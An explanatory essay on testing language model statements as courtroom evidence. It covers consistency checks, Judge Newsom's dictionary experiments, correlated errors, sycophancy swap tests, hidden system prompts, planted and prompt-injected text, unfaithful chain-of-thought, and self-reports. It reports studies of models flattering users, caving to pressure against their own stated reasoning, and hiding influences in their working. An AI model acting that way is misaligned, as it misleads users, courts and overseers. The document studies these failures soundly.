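Each version needs several runs, because otherwise the expert can't tell the effect of the wording from chance. *FormInv* (2026) separated the two by giving eight models mathematical problems in their original wording and in paraphrases, and running each version eight times. It counted a failure as systematic if a model that could handle the original got a paraphrase right in no more than a quarter of the runs. The rate of systematic failure was 4.0% for DeepSeek V3, 35.4% for Claude Haiku, and between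 8% and 19% for the other six. Nearly all of Haiku's failures were systematic, so asking again in the same words would not have exposed them.

More encouragingly, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five leading models gave the same moral judgment after a paraphrase at least 90% of the time. But on hard cases, pairs of those models agreed only about 54% of the time when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. Two models can therefore each be consistent on a question and still give opposite answers.

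### Asking linked questions

Probabilities have to obey certain rules whatever the facts turn out to be. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses these rules to test language models' forecasts before the outcomes are known. The same tests work for an event that can never happen, such as the shop's trading with the street open.

| Check | Rule | An answer about the shop that would fail |
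|---|---|---|
| Negation | A claim and its denial must add up to 100% | 80% that the loss exceeded $300,000, and 35% that it didn't |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one claim must get the same probability | 80% that the shop "lost more than $300,000", and 60% that its loss "was above $300,000" |
| Consequence | A claim can't be more probable than something that follows from it | 85% that the loss exceeded $400,000, and 80% that it exceeded $300,000 |
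| And/or | The probabilities of two claims must add up to the probability of "either" plus the probability of "both" | 80% for the shop's loss and 40% for a similar loss next door, with 85% for either and 50% for both |

In the first failure, someone who trusted both numbers enough to bet on them would be certain to lose money. They would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the loss exceeded $300,000, and 35 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it didn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they would spend $1.15 to receive $1.

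Small violations may come from random sampling, so the expert should average several runs before applying the checks. If the violation is large, with the model giving 80% to the claim and 35% to its denial, for example, the shop has no good reason to show the jury the 80% rather than the 65% that the other answer implies.

### Judge Newsom's experiments

A few judges have used models to find out what ordinary words mean. Word meaning is a good test case for consistency because courts often give the words of a contract or statute the meaning ordinary readers would give them, and researchers can ask ordinary readers what the words mean.

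The best-known experiments are those of Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a child had been injured on an in-ground trampoline, and the Eleventh Circuit had to decide whether the insurance of the contractor who installed it covered the claim. The parties disputed whether the installation was "landscaping". Newsom found the dictionaries inconclusive, so his clerk asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. The answer described changes to land for aesthetic or practical purposes, including paths and fences. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and ChatGPT answered that it could be. Google's Bard gave a similar definition but was more equivocal about the trampoline.

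The experiment didn't affect the result, because the contractor lost for having denied on his insurance application that he built recreational equipment. Newsom described the experiment in a separate concurring opinion and proposed that judges consider models alongside dictionaries. His main reason was that models are trained on an enormous amount of everyday writing. He added that they take account of context, cost little, and let a judge publish the exact question and answer, whereas judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary over another. He thought surveys of the public were impractical. He also listed dangers, including false answers and the underrepresentation of people who write little online. In hindsight, he thought it was a mistake to ask about the trampoline, because models are better suited to defining a word than to applying it to a set of facts. He advised judges to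 try several wordings and several models and to report the range of results.

Newsom went further in *United States v. Deleon*, where the Eleventh Circuit (2024) upheld a longer sentence for a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. The longer sentence depended on whether the robber had "physically restrained" the cashier, a phrase Newsom could not find in any reputable dictionary. He asked Claude twice for the phrase's ordinary meaning, and the answers differed slightly, which worried him. He then put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, each time in a new conversation. The 30 answers varied in length and in their examples but shared what he called a "common core", the use of bodily force or some device. He agreed that precedent required the longer sentence but thought the precedent was wrong.

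Newsom came to see the variation as a strength. He argued that if someone asked every speaker of American English what the phrase means, their answers would also vary in the details but agree on the core meaning.

The model's answers resemble a survey less than they seem to, because they vary through random sampling of tokens rather than differences between people. A developer could remove most of the variation by lowering the temperature, without any change in how people speak. Newsom also used only one wording, which contained the word "physically", so it is unsurprising that the answers mentioned physical force. The 30 answers don't show whether ordinary people would describe a cashier at gunpoint as physically restrained, which was the question in the case.

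### The critics' experiments

In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argue that judges should not ask chatbots directly what a legal text means. They describe an experiment in which Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times. ChatGPT answered yes 68 times. It answered 18 times that the installation could count, but not in the traditional sense of "landscaping", and 14 times that it could count under certain conditions. Newsom asked once, so he could not have known how often he would get a plain yes. But none of the 100 answers was a plain no, which gives some support to his idea of a common core.

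Waldon and colleagues then tried to obtain biased answers with questions that looked neutral. They used Ministral 8B, a small open model, with a low temperature and a fixed random seed so that others could reproduce the results. Newsom's exact wording produced answers much like the ones he received, but subtle changes in wording could produce opposite results. Newsom thinks full disclosure of the questions would deter judges and lawyers from shopping for answers, but readers can't object to a slanted question that looks neutral to them. The experiment used one model, two phrases and one random seed, and Waldon and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept.

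*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test that compares models with people. It used 138 invented insurance disputes that 1,338 native English speakers had already judged, with about 30 judgments for each dispute. Each of 15 models was given every dispute in nine wordings. In one, the model had to say whether the customer was covered, "yes or no". Another reversed this to "no or yes", and in others the model had to agree or disagree that the customer was, or was not, covered. Of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute, only 9 produced the same verdict in all nine wordings.

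GPT-4, the best model, was more consistent than that figure suggests. It was unanimous on only five of the 138 disputes, but it gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine wordings on 125 of them. Some wordings were also confusing even for people, such as asking whether one disagrees that a person is not covered. Simpler changes in wording still had an effect. After Purushothama and colleagues set aside the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous on only a third of the items.

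GPT-4 also came closest to the human readers. Its probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought a customer was covered (R² = 0.60). With the best possible cutoff, they predicted the majority's view in 83% of the disputes, whereas always predicting "covered" would have been right in 61%. So GPT-4 had learned something about how people read these policies, but it could still be badly wrong. In one dispute, an artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and she claims under a policy that covers a sudden flow of water. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people did.

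### The defenders' replies and later uses

Defenders can fairly object that these experiments used old or small models in an artificial way. Purushothama and colleagues measured the probability of the first word of the answer, so the models had no chance to reason first. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from scoring methods that rely on such probabilities or on rigid matching of answers. However, Purushothama and colleagues compared their measure with the models' written answers and thought their measure was more robust. Their code is public, so a party who wants to rely on a current model could run the same 138 disputes on it.

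Defenders also have direct evidence. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compared eight models with ordinary people and legal professionals. Ordinary people tend to expect courts to enforce contract terms that they find unfair and never truly agreed to. All eight models showed the same pattern, and most were closer to the ordinary people than to the professionals. This counters the worry that models have mainly absorbed lawyers' views, but it doesn't show that models are right about what a particular word means.

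Newsom held to his view in 2026, according to Ronald Sandgrund's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026). He and his law clerk Alana Frederick argued that models can shed light on the "ordinary understanding" of a text, which depends more on context than the text's abstract meaning does. Sandgrund had spent nearly three years asking chatbots about Wilderness Frisbee, a game with apparently only one published description. No two answers matched, and many were largely invented, until the three leading models suddenly gave accurate and consistent answers in June 2026.

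Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein (2026) still conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They were responding partly to case studies by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman that had persuaded some readers that models could interpret contracts, and they found that those results depended heavily on minor choices in how the researchers ran the models.

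Other judges have used models for related questions. In an animal cruelty case, Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia's highest court asked a model whether a dog would be harmed after more than an hour in a car in 98-degree heat, to check what counts as common knowledge. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes Deahl's question as more specific than Newsom's. It objects that asking for a word's ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer.

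That objection can affect the outcome of a case. Suppose the shop's insurance policy pays if the street is "closed", and one lane stayed open throughout the works. Suppose also that in a survey of 100 people, 55 think the street was not closed and 45 think it was. In Colorado, as Sandgrund explains, courts resolve an ambiguous term in favor of the policyholder, so the shop could win because readers disagree. A model that gave the same definition of "closed" 30 times would not show this disagreement.

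Miller, in *Extraordinary Meaning*, would have judges generate many chatbot answers and sort them into categories to look for a common core. That is better than relying on one answer, but it can't show whether the categories match real people's views. Surveys can show this, and courts already accept them in trademark cases as evidence of what consumers understand. Waldon and colleagues suggest a safer use of chatbots, asking them for arguments about a text that the judge may have overlooked. The judge can then assess each argument on its merits without trusting the model.

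### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Inconsistency limits how accurate a model can be. If a model favors one party on 14 of 20 runs and the other on 6, a run chosen at random has at most a 70% chance of being right. A party who offers a single answer to a yes-or-no question therefore needs to show that the model usually gives that answer.

High consistency removes this limit, but it does not show that a model's answers are correct. In the test of law school admission questions, the leading models' few errors were the same on all five runs, so taking the most common answer could not correct them. Three of the 15 models that Purushothama and colleagues tested gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes when the question ended "yes or no", which suggests that their answers did not depend on the facts. A model that gave every claim a probability of 50% would pass all four probability checks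 in the table, but its answers would give no information about which claims are true.

A judge who chose a model for its consistency could pick the less accurate one. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked models to make 30 classifications of legal documents under 12 conditions each. OpenAI's Astra gave the same answer under all 12 conditions on 28 of the 30, but six of those answers were wrong. Anthropic's Sonnet was consistent on only 25, and one of those answers was wrong. Sonnet was therefore right under every condition on 24 classifications and Astra on 22. That difference is small and could easily be chance, but Astra's greater consistency clearly did not indicate greater accuracy.

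Questions about word meaning need a slightly different standard. If 60% of people would call the street closed, a model that answered "closed" on 60% of runs might be a good guide to public opinion. The 60% should stay the same when the question is reworded, and a survey would still have to confirm that figure.

### When several models agree

Suppose the shop asks three models whether the loss exceeded $300,000 and gets a yes from all three. The second and third answers add less evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

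If three models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If their errors are fully shared, all three are wrong in 20% of cases. The table shows how much three matching answers should persuade someone who initially thought the claim was equally likely to be true or false. In the middle row, the models' errors are fully shared half the time and independent the other half.

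| Errors | All three wrong | Probability that the claim is true after all three answer yes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| Shared half the time | 10.4% | 86% |
| Fully shared | 20% | 80% |

With fully shared errors, the second and third models add nothing to the 80% that the first one provides.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Choosing the best model from each of three companies therefore doesn't guarantee three independent answers.

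The models' answers to the disputes that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used show a similar pattern. GPT-4o agreed with the court's decision 54% of the time and Claude 3.5 53% of the time. The two models agreed with each other on 79% of the questions, but would have agreed on only about half if their errors were unrelated. The summaries of the disputes may have accidentally favored one side, which would push both models the same way, but a summary written by a party could do that too.

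Taking a vote doesn't solve the problem, because models often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

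The evidence closest to the shop's case concerns rough numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.591, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical apart from scale. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent estimates that n correlated ones are worth:

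effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Thirty models with that correlation are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones, and three are equivalent to about 1.4. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than about 1.7. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. The correlation between runs of the same model was 0.906, so 30 runs are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates. Larger models may differ, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect their errors to be less alike.

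Asking a second model can still help. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and the parties know to look further. In Demir's test, pairing models this way roughly halved wrong citations but required more human review.

The shop could use its own validation study to measure how much two models' errors overlap. The model in that study was wrong about 77 of the 200 test shops, or 38.5%. Suppose a second model is also wrong about 77. If the errors were unrelated, the second model should be wrong about roughly 30 of the shops that the first model got wrong. If it is wrong about 65 of them, its agreement with the first model adds very little evidence.

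The models' sources matter as well. If three models base their $420,000 figure on the same news report, the jury will hear one reporter's figure three times. Sales records from shops on streets that stayed open would be a separate source, even if one of the same models added them up.

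## Testing for influence and questioning the model

A model's answers can be consistent and still all favor one side. When a human witness favors one side, lawyers look for a motive, such as a payment from the shop. A language model has no stake in the lawsuit, but several people can slant what it produces. The owner words the question, the company running the service writes hidden instructions, the developer decides what to reward in training, and outsiders can plant text for the model to read. The nearest substitute for testing a witness's sincerity is to change each of these influences and see whether the $420,000 figure changes.

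### The person asking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to lean toward the view the questioner holds or wants. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people state which way they were leaning on a decision and then discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. They also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models. These were about as sycophantic on average, and there was no upward trend over time.

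Claude's rate of sycophancy varies by subject. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, the two subjects with the highest rates.

A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded, in ways a lawyer might not expect. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models whether one of two reasonable options, such as two names for a cat, was better. Stating a preference first ("I've settled on Luna") raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the models. But many newer models agreed less often when the question ended with "right?", which lawyers learn to recognize as leading. Nearly all agreed more often when it ended with "maybe?" instead. An owner who asks about a loss of "$400,000, maybe?" could therefore influence the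 model more than one who asks "$400,000, right?"

Sycophantic advice doesn't always mislead the person who receives it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who had leaned in opposite directions moved closer together after using the chatbot, and their answers to questions with a correct answer became slightly more accurate. This is probably because users expect some flattery and discount it. Jurors who see only the printout can't do this, because they don't know what the owner told the model.

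### Exchanging the two sides' prompts

The construction company's expert can measure the owner's influence with a swap test. She writes prompts with identical facts and documents, changing only which side the user is on. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar template for legal arguments, with a blank for the favored party. She runs each prompt 20 times on the model version that answered the owner. Suppose she gets these results.

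| User described in the prompt | Answers above $300,000, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Owner of the shop | 17 |
| No side given | 12 |
| Construction company | 9 |

If the user's side made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 17 and 9 would occur in only about one test in 50. The facts about the shop are the same in every prompt, so the gap is evidence about the model, not the loss. A judge who admits the owner's answer should let the jury see the whole table.

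Researchers have found this kind of gap in moral disputes. *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for sycophancy, presented 11 models with conflicts told from either side, and the models tended to affirm whichever side the user took. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments with their answers to users and found the answers more agreeable or noncommittal.

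A swap test is more informative when the correct answer is known. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) turns factual questions into a bet between the user and a friend, so that any preference for the user's side shows up as an error. The shop's validation study could do the same by asking about each test shop once as its owner and once as its opponent. An error rate measured with neutral questions may understate the error when the person asking wants a large number.

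The swap test can't detect an influence that affects both sides' prompts equally. If the service's instructions favor high estimates, the owner and the construction company may both get an estimate of $420,000.

### Hidden instructions

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. Users noticed because the remarks were out of place, but they would probably not notice if a model had been instructed to estimate business losses generously.

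Such an instruction can have a large effect. When Conlon and Schwardmann told their chatbot to be more sycophantic, its tilt toward arguments supporting the user rose from 29 to 59 points. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) had models summarize 200 Swiss court decisions for readers in different legal roles. The summaries for a plaintiff's attorney scored significantly higher on bias than those for a judge.

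Even an instruction that looks neutral can distort an answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) traces a model's invented file name to a line in the system prompt telling it to respond with "NO other text". Without that line, the model reported that the file was missing.

The most direct test is to obtain the system prompt and rerun the question with and without it. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) argues that anyone offering a model's output in court should have to describe how the model was set up, including its tools and web access. If the provider won't release the system prompt, the expert may be able to use the same model through the developer's programming interface with her own instructions. A different answer would suggest that something in the service's setup matters, though not necessarily the system prompt.

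### The developer's choices

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting dishonest answers, because people often enjoy agreement and a company earns more if people enjoy its product.

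Training can also give models leanings of their own. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested models on 50 public-policy questions. When users asked for an argument, every model would argue either side. When users asked for advice on a real decision, the models responded less to the user's stated preference but were no less opinionated. The slant in their advice was therefore not due to an inability to argue the other side.

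That matters more to the legislator than to the shop. A legislator deciding whether to support a compensation fund could ask a model for the best case on each side before asking for advice, and compare models from several developers. The comparison is most important when the developer has a financial interest in the answer, as it would with a bill to regulate AI companies. But agreement among the models is limited reassurance, since they often share errors and their developers may share interests.

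### Planted text

Outsiders can influence a model by publishing text that may end up in its training data or web search results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network of sites called Pravda in about a third of its tests. Other researchers later found a much lower rate and argued that chatbots relied on the network mainly when reliable sources were scarce. Reliable sources are scarce for a question about one small shop, so if a shopkeepers' association published dozens of pages asserting that road works cut sales by 30%, the model might find little else.

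The expert can remove each retrieved page in turn and ask the model again. If the estimate falls to $280,000 without the association's pages, the jury should hear about the association. She can't remove text that the model was trained on, but she can ask a model whose training ended before the pages appeared.

The other side can also plant text in the documents it hands over. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes experiments in which plain text on a suspect's disk caused an investigator's model to mislabel photographs it could not see. The model could treat the text as an instruction, where a human reader would see a claim. Human review offers little protection if nobody reads the file, which is likely when people use a model because there are too many files to read.

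### Can questioning replace cross-examination?

The hearsay rule relies heavily on cross-examination, and many lawyers think a machine can't undergo it. Taff-Rice (2026) states that view in her title, *You can't cross examine a machine*. Jicho T and Chatterjee (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Witness*, extend it to the machine's manufacturer and the investigators who operate it.

Unlike a breath-test machine, a language model can answer questions about its output. e-Discovery Team's *Cross-Examine Your AI*, a guide for lawyers, recommends asking a model to explain its reasoning step by step and testing whether its answers are consistent. An expert can also return to the same point in the conversation and try a different question, which is impossible with a human witness because a person would remember the first attempt.

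Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used this property in about 760,000 replays with eleven leading models. Each replay contained a question, the model's answer, the user's pushback, and a request to answer again. A matching replay was identical except that it left out the pushback. Suppose the shop's model drops below $300,000 in 60% of replays when the user objects and in 15% when the user doesn't. The objection then accounts for 45 percentage points, and the other 15 are the model's ordinary variation.

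The type of objection mattered a great deal. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often after a user stated the opposite opinion, but only about 5 points more often after a user mildly disputed the answer without giving an opinion. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points after an opposite opinion and 22 after a mild dispute. The effects were also much larger when a model gave divided answers before any pressure, as the shop's model does. An expert should therefore try several kinds of objection and report them all.

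The main weakness of questioning a model is that the model may abandon a correct answer. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on 100 questions. Another language model played a stubborn user who believed something false, and each conversation lasted up to 25 turns.

| Model | Endorsed the false belief within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
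| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model was wrong from the start. Few lawyers would get 25 turns in front of a jury, but an expert preparing for trial could take as many as she liked and show only the last one.

A model's retraction is much weaker evidence of a mistake than one from a human witness, who usually has a reason not to back down. Suppose that sustained pressure makes a model abandon 90% of its wrong answers and 70% of its right ones. If jurors first think an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, a retraction should raise the probability that it was wrong from 50% to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%.

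A retraction deserves more attention if it comes with a checkable calculation. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and when a user stated the opposite opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. If the shop's model lowers its estimate because it had counted refunds as sales, the construction company can look for the refunds in the ledgers. The company learns very little about the loss if the model just apologizes and offers a smaller number.

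### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A cross-examiner also asks how a witness reached a conclusion. A model can write out its working, but the working may leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favors option B. If the hint changes the answer, the working should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in experiments published in 2025, reasoning models, which are trained to write out working, mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

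Models may also invent reasoning to reach an answer that someone has supplied. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that models often do this when a hint contains the correct answer, and that they sometimes fix a mistake in the final answer without correcting it in the written steps. The shop's owner told the model that the loss was "at least $400,000". The written steps might present 5% growth as a finding about the local economy when the model had picked that rate to produce a loss of that size.

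Written working is still useful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than other models, although they can leave out important factors. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that working tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but that models sometimes keep writing long after they have reached it. A court therefore has more reason to trust the working behind a long sum than behind a judgment about what the shop would have sold.

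The working can expose a false answer. Tang and colleagues examined cases in which a model gave in to the stubborn user and its working was available. The working still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of these cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in at the twelfth turn, although it wrote in its working that agreeing would be a lie. Such a case is the closest parallel to an insincere witness, and a good reason to request the working in discovery. It may have to come from the provider, since some services hide the working or return it only in encrypted form.

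*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests checking whether a step matters by replacing it with its opposite and seeing whether the answer changes. If the working includes 5% sales growth at similar shops, an expert could change this to a 5% fall and let the model continue. The estimated loss should drop from $420,000 to $280,000. If it stays the same, the growth rate was not the reason for the estimate. This test requires a model whose working the expert can edit, usually an open one.

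### What interpretability tools can add

Interpretability tools try to explain a model by reading its internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of these tools on two open models. They first found the causes of unexpected answers by editing prompts and collecting 30 responses to each version. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 incorrectly described a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2.

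The researchers then asked another AI system to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behavior. Its predictions were no better with the interpretability tools than with the conversation alone. The tools often revealed the relevant concepts but almost never showed how one caused another. Similar tools have helped in tests where researchers trained a model to hide something, so they may still give investigators leads. But an expert who used one to explain why the model chose $420,000 would struggle to show that her method was reliable. She would do better to edit the prompt and report whether the figure changed.

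Some influences can't be tested with such a simple experiment. Nobody outside the company can retrain a commercial model without user ratings to see how its estimates would change. Interpretability tools would be most valuable in these cases, but their results are hard to check.

### A model's statements about itself

The shop's printout includes the claim that the model read the ledgers. The owner might also ask the model whether it was impartial and get a reassuring reply. The claim and the reply are both self-reports, which are statements by a model about its own states, reasons or past conduct.

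Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions that a self-report must meet before it counts as evidence of a model's inner states. The reference condition requires "I" to refer to the system producing the words, so a model writing a fictional character's diary fails it. The causation condition requires the state to help produce the report. A recording of someone saying that it is raining is not evidence of today's weather, because today's weather did not cause the words.

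To make these conditions testable, Šekrst proposes three requirements:

1. The report stays the same when someone frames the question differently, even if the new framing assumes the opposite answer.
2. "I" refers to the system under every framing.
3. Either no stage of training made the wording the model's default, or changing an independently identified internal state, with the prompt held fixed, changes the report.

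Šekrst applied them to statements about consciousness from two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The study used 40 fixed test items and about 90,000 outputs, and followed the models through 66 pretraining checkpoints and OLMo 2 through three stages of post-training. It also counted relevant phrases in the training text. The finished OLMo 2 model's answers depended heavily on how the question was asked.

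| Prompt, run 25 times | Claimed to be conscious | Denied it |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you conscious?" | 2 | 23 |
| The same question, asking for one word and no hedging | 9 | 15 |
| An instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly | 19 | 6 |

When the prompt asked for a diary entry as itself, the same model described an ordinary human day in 24 of 25 attempts.

The usual denial of consciousness can be traced to the training text. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appeared in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's pretraining text, but it appeared about 2,660 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues that OLMo 2's developers used in post-training. Later training favored answers that people or automated graders preferred, and neither could see the model's inner states. The training would have produced the same denials whether they were true or false. Šekrst therefore concludes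 that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious.

The models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion numerical settings, far fewer than leading commercial models, so the results may not apply to them. Šekrst concludes only that nobody has shown that the causation condition is met.

Experiments on larger models partly support that caution. Šekrst describes a 2025 study in which Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into Claude models and checked whether they reported it. The best models did so about 20% of the time under favorable conditions, with almost no false reports. If the false-report rate were 1% and the prior probability of an insertion were 50%, a positive report would raise that probability to about 95%, while no report would lower it only to about 45%. So a self-report can be good evidence in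 a narrow setting, even if its absence means little. But detecting an inserted concept is very different from knowing why the model estimated a loss at $420,000. Karvonen and colleagues looked for such self-knowledge in two small models and found none. A model trained to predict its own behavior did no better than another model trained on the same data.

The claim to have read the ledgers is easier to settle, because the service's logs should show whether the model opened the file. e-Discovery Team's *From Ships to Silicon* (2025) suggests that courts may have to rely on logs, audit trails and technical experts for answers that a human witness would give in person. To test the claim of impartiality, an expert could borrow Šekrst's first requirement and ask the model whether it was fair to both sides, then ask again in a way that assumes it favored the owner. If the model's answer changes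 to match the question, the judge should exclude the claim of impartiality, because it is no more reliable than the admission of bias.

A model's statement that it is "80% confident" is an exception, because a validation study can check such statements against known answers, however the model produced them. Claims about consciousness have no known answers to compare them with, and checking a model's claim to be impartial requires testing its conduct.

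A model's description of its own behavior may be wrong. A model could answer that its estimates never depend on who is asking, and still produce higher figures for shop owners than for their opponents. So to find out whether the shop's model would have given the other side the same figure, the construction company should enter the other side's prompt and count the answers rather than ask the model.

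## Deciding how much weight an admitted statement carries

If the judge lets the jury see the printout, the jurors must decide how much it should change their minds. By then they have heard the owner testify, looked at the ledgers, and perhaps heard the construction company's expert describe her swap test.

### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the strength of a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio. It compares how often the evidence would turn up if a claim were true with how often it would turn up if the claim were false:

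likelihood ratio = P(statement | claim true) ÷ P(statement | claim false)

Suppose the shop used a better model than the one in the earlier validation study. In tests on comparable shops, this model's output puts the loss above $300,000 in 80 of 100 cases where the loss is that large and in 20 of 100 where it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4.

To apply the ratio, a juror multiplies it by the odds they believed before seeing the printout. If the juror thought there was a 30% chance that the loss exceeded $300,000, those odds were 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by the ratio, 4, gives odds of 1.71, which is a probability of 1.71 ÷ 2.71, or about 63%.

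The same calculation is easier to follow with counts. Of 1,000 shops like this one, 300 would have had a loss that large, and the model would correctly identify 240 of them. It would also wrongly identify 140 of the other 700 as having had such a loss. So it would be right about 240 of the 380 shops it identified, or 63%.

A likelihood ratio of 4 should move a juror who thought the shop's claim was 10% likely to be true to about 31%, and one who thought it was 50% likely to 80%. Only the second juror would be right to treat the model's 80% detection rate for large losses as the probability that the claim is true. In a civil trial, the shop has to show only that its claim is more likely than not, so this ratio is enough to persuade anyone who started above 20%.

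A statement from the model in the earlier study should not get this weight. The model produced the statement that sales had passed the relevant mark for all 200 test shops, so it was certain to produce it whether or not the claim was true. The statement's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a juror who thought the claim 30% likely before hearing it should still think so afterward. The statement isn't relevant under Rule 401, because it makes the claim neither more nor less probable.

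The ratio is also an estimate from only 100 cases of each kind. The true ratio could plausibly be from 2.7 to 6, which would put the juror's probability between 53% and 72%. The estimate applies to a single answer, so it would be too high if the owner had picked the best of ten answers.

### When the model read what the witnesses read

The model's answer is often based on documents that the jury already knows about. Suppose the owner and an accountant have described the ledgers and a news report, and the model read the same documents. In the tests, documents like these pointed to a large loss in 80 of 100 cases where there was one and in 20 of 100 where there wasn't. The documents alone therefore have a ratio of 4, which raises the juror's estimate of the probability of a large loss from 30% to 63%.

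The juror should then ask how much the model's statement adds beyond the papers. Suppose the papers pointed to a large loss at 100 shops, of which 80 had one and 20 did not. If the model also reported a large loss for 76 of the 80 and 15 of the 20, its ratio for these shops is 0.95 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.27.

| Evidence the juror has counted | Combined ratio | Probability that the loss exceeded $300,000 |
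|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30% |
| The papers | 4 | 63% |
| The papers and the model, allowing for the overlap | 5.1 | 68% |
| The papers and the model, as if they were independent | 16 | 87% |

A juror who treats the model as a separate witness counts the papers twice and reaches an estimate 19 percentage points too high. The overlap would be smaller if the model had access to information the witnesses lacked, such as sales records from comparable shops. But if the model identified a ledger entry that the accountant had missed, the shop's lawyer should show the jury that entry.

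### Do people give AI too much weight or too little?

Jurors won't do these calculations, so it matters how people weigh AI in practice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Many experiments measure neither, because they record whether people follow the advice but not whether it was correct.

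*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two experiments, each with about 1,700 people in Japan. Participants read about a killing within a family and rated, on an eight-point scale, whether the defendant should go to prison or receive a suspended sentence. A judge recommended one sentence and an AI system recommended the other. Ratings did not detectably depend on which of them recommended prison, whereas a history of domestic violence in the first experiment lowered the average rating from 5.2 to 3.4. Watamura and colleagues suggest that jurors may value the two opinions equally, but the results would look the same if participants had ignored both, because the judge and the AI always disagreed and every participant received advice.

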